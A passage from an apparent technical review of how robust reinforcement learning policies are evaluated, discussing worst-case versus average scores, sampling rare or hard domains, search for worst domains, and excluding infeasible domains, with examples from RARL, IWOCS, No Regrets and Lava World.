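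RARL and TD3 also swap ranks between the average and the worst case, and on HalfCheetah and Hopper both differences exceed the spread. RARL's better worst case on Hopper is hardly useful, though, because its return is 170 in its worst domain and only 276 on average, compared with 69 and 733 for TD3. Zouitine and colleagues take RARL as an example of how training for robustness can produce policies of little practical use.

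In the paper on static problems, M2TD3 had the better worst-case score and domain randomisation the better average in six of eleven settings. But a new method, IWOCS, had the highest overall score on both measures. IWOCS repeatedly finds the worst domain for its current policy, trains a specialist there and adds it to a collection. In states that no specialist covers, it uses a policy trained with domain randomisation. Relative to M2TD3's 1.00, IWOCS scored 1.88 in the worst case and 3.01 on average, compared with an average of 1.21 for domain randomisation. The two aims therefore don't always conflict, although IWOCS did poorly in the worst cases on Ant. The other methods' scores also came from an earlier paper rather than new runs.

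To maximise CVaR, Foffano and colleagues trained policies on artificial trajectories that a generative model had steered towards low returns. They report better results than existing robust methods when the physical parameters changed. Results were less encouraging in the broadest recent comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 robust algorithms under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust algorithms did better than standard ones on average, but both got much worse as the disturbances became stronger. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

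### Worst levels from a large sample

Researchers who train agents on generated mazes often test them on a few hand-made ones and report the average. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) object in *No Regrets* that the hand-made mazes are arbitrary and don't test the claim that an agent can cope with the hardest solvable levels. They instead sample 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the α% with the lowest success rates. They then run the agent again on those levels and report the new success rate.

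The second run is necessary because some levels have low scores only through bad luck. If an agent's true success rate is 50% on every level, it will still fail at least eight of ten attempts on about 5% of them. Reporting those first scores would make the agent look much worse than it is. The second run removes this error, but the selected levels are not exactly the hardest, so on average the result slightly overestimates the agent's score on the hardest levels.

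On JaxNav, a simulated robot navigation task, all the training methods had similar success rates over the full sample, but the researchers' own method, which trains on levels that the agent solves only sometimes, did best on the worst levels. On Minigrid, a set of grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-made levels, but the same method was clearly ahead on the worst sampled ones. The researchers introduced both the measure and the winning method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. A CVaR score also still depends on the generator, because when the researchers halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid, the methods scored about the same even on the worst levels.

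### Rare domains

The minimum depends even more on which domains the tester includes. In the ten-floor example, B wins by 400 to zero. If the tester leaves out floor 1, A wins by 600 to 500. The minimum doesn't depend on how often floor 1 occurs, so B would win even if only one floor in a million were that slippery.

The ranges in the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite are also a matter of choice. Ant's torso mass goes up to 3.0, about nine times its default of 0.33. Hopper's default torso mass is listed as 3.53, but the test range is 0.1 to 3.0, so the test excludes the domain in which TD3 trained.

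If the tester samples the domains, the minimum usually looks better than it is, because the sample may miss the worst domain. A tester who picks three of the ten floors at random has a 70% chance of missing floor 1, and A's minimum will then be at least 600. To have a 95% chance of including at least one domain of a kind that has probability 1%, the tester needs n independent draws, where

(1 − 0.01)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

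A tester needs 299 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one domain of a kind that has probability 1%, and 2,995 draws if the probability is 0.1%. With 20 draws, the chance of missing the 1% kind is 82%. The lowest score in the sample also tends to fall as the tester adds domains, so the lowest scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

Noise in the rollouts has the opposite effect, because the lowest of many measured returns is often low partly by chance. The suite runs five episodes per seed in each domain, so its worst-case scores may be too low.

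A tester can also search for the worst domain instead of sampling. A grid with ten values per parameter has 1,000 domains when there are three parameters, but ten billion when there are ten. IWOCS can use an evolutionary search, which tries some parameter settings and then focuses on settings near the worst ones. Such a search can stop at a domain that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Once enough rollouts confirm a low return, the tester knows that the minimum over all domains is at least that low, but not how much lower it might be.

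### Impossible domains

If every policy returns zero in one domain and no return is negative, every policy's minimum is zero, so the minimum can't rank them. Training to maximise the minimum can also produce a policy that doesn't attempt the task. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, give the example of a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one. One cabinet is locked, and the robot loses points for a failed attempt. An adversary will always put the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot does best by never trying.

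Their solution is to count only feasible domains, meaning those where some policy can reach a chosen return λ:

F_λ = { Θ : η_Θ(π*_Θ) ≥ λ }

During training, the adversary receives a large penalty for choosing a domain outside this set. This rules out the locked cabinet, so the robot learns to look for the bowl.

The researchers tested this in Lava World, a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent loses one point per step until it finds a hidden goal, and 15 points if it steps into the lava, which ends the episode. Some goals are in the lava, and setting λ = −10 excludes them. Agents trained for the minimum over all goals learned to jump straight into the lava. So did agents trained with domain randomisation, because most goals were in the lava. Agents trained only on feasible goals had the best worst-case score for goals on the platform. In three MuJoCo tasks with random pushes, this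 method also did well at every value of λ, while domain randomisation did well only at some.

However, finding out which domains are feasible requires training a specialist in each. For their final tests, Lanier and colleagues trained seven specialists at each of 121 settings, or 847 per robot. If the specialists train badly, a difficult but possible domain will be left out of the test, and the policy will look more robust than it is. Excluding infeasible domains also leaves out real sites that a customer might still buy a robot for, such as a warehouse with a blocked corridor.

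The choice of λ can also change the ranking. Suppose the best possible return on floor 1 is 450. With λ = 400, floor 1 stays in the set and B wins by 400 to zero. With λ = 500, floor 1 drops out and A wins by 600 to 500.
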